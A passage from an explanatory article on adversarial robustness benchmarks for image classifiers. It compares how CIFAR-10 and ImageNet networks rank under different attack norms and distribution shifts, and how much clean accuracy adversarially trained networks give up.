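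More training data helped under both kinds of shift. Real photographs improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks by more than expected from the usual score, but otherwise had no clear advantage over generated ones.

Scionis and colleagues measured the accuracy of 30 networks over the whole range of ε, using several norms. Under ℓ2 changes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as ε varied. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of networks, both ImageNet networks, whose order reversed above the usual limit. They tested each network on 1,000 images, so a score near 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points, and some of the changes in rank may be noise.

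Models do worse when the attacker can choose among very different attacks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarizes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When each model faced its worst attack, robust accuracy was below random guessing, even for models whose average had improved.

Training against one kind of change may not help with another. In an example by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 74.4% on unattacked CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, while three ℓ∞-robust networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average over all corruptions, however. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns, and the networks became more robust to new shapes but not to new colors.

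Robust accuracy also counts an image with one rare vulnerability the same as an image that almost any change can break. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) proposed measuring how hard it is to find a successful change when the attacker can search only in certain directions. By this measure, data augmentation alone can make a network more robust without changing its robust accuracy.

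### ImageNet

A CIFAR-10 network cannot classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so only the training methods can carry over, and different methods rank highest on the two leaderboards. All of the top five CIFAR-10 entries used generated images, while 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries used no additional data. The best ImageNet entries include large vision transformers, but the highest transformer on the CIFAR-10 list ranks 44th. That rank partly reflects which networks developers have submitted, since the list omits the stronger transformer by Huang and colleagues. These differences, along with the small gains from generated images on ImageNet, make a method's CIFAR-10 rank a poor guide to its value on ImageNet.

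In tests by Li and colleagues, ImageNet networks also lost an average of 27 points of robust accuracy on shifted images and 22 points under unfamiliar attacks.

### The accuracy that robust networks give up

Papers on adversarial training report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with that of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench entries with the best published accuracy on each dataset and with the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same architecture. For 94 entries, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used one for a related architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

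| Benchmark | Entries | Compared with best model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the most accurate model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the models also differ in design and training data. CoCa, which has the best ImageNet accuracy at 91.0%, learned from billions of images. Bunzel also reports results that exclude models trained on additional data, but the best ImageNet accuracy there is still 91.0%, so those results apparently still include CoCa.

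The last column is the most reliable, especially for CIFAR-100. Bunzel reports that the CIFAR-100 network with MeanSparse is 20.2 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, the figure used for a WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. Bunzel's ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

These averages also cover entries going back to 2018, including four CIFAR-10 defenses with less than 2% robust accuracy. Recent networks lose less accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the best WRN-28-10 by Wang and colleagues misclassifies 7.6% of them, compared with about 4% for an ordinary WRN-28-10, though on CIFAR-100 the gap is still 8.2 points by Bunzel's reference figures. Bunzel argues that companies need such figures to decide whether robustness is worth the additional errors, since these occur even when nobody attacks the network.
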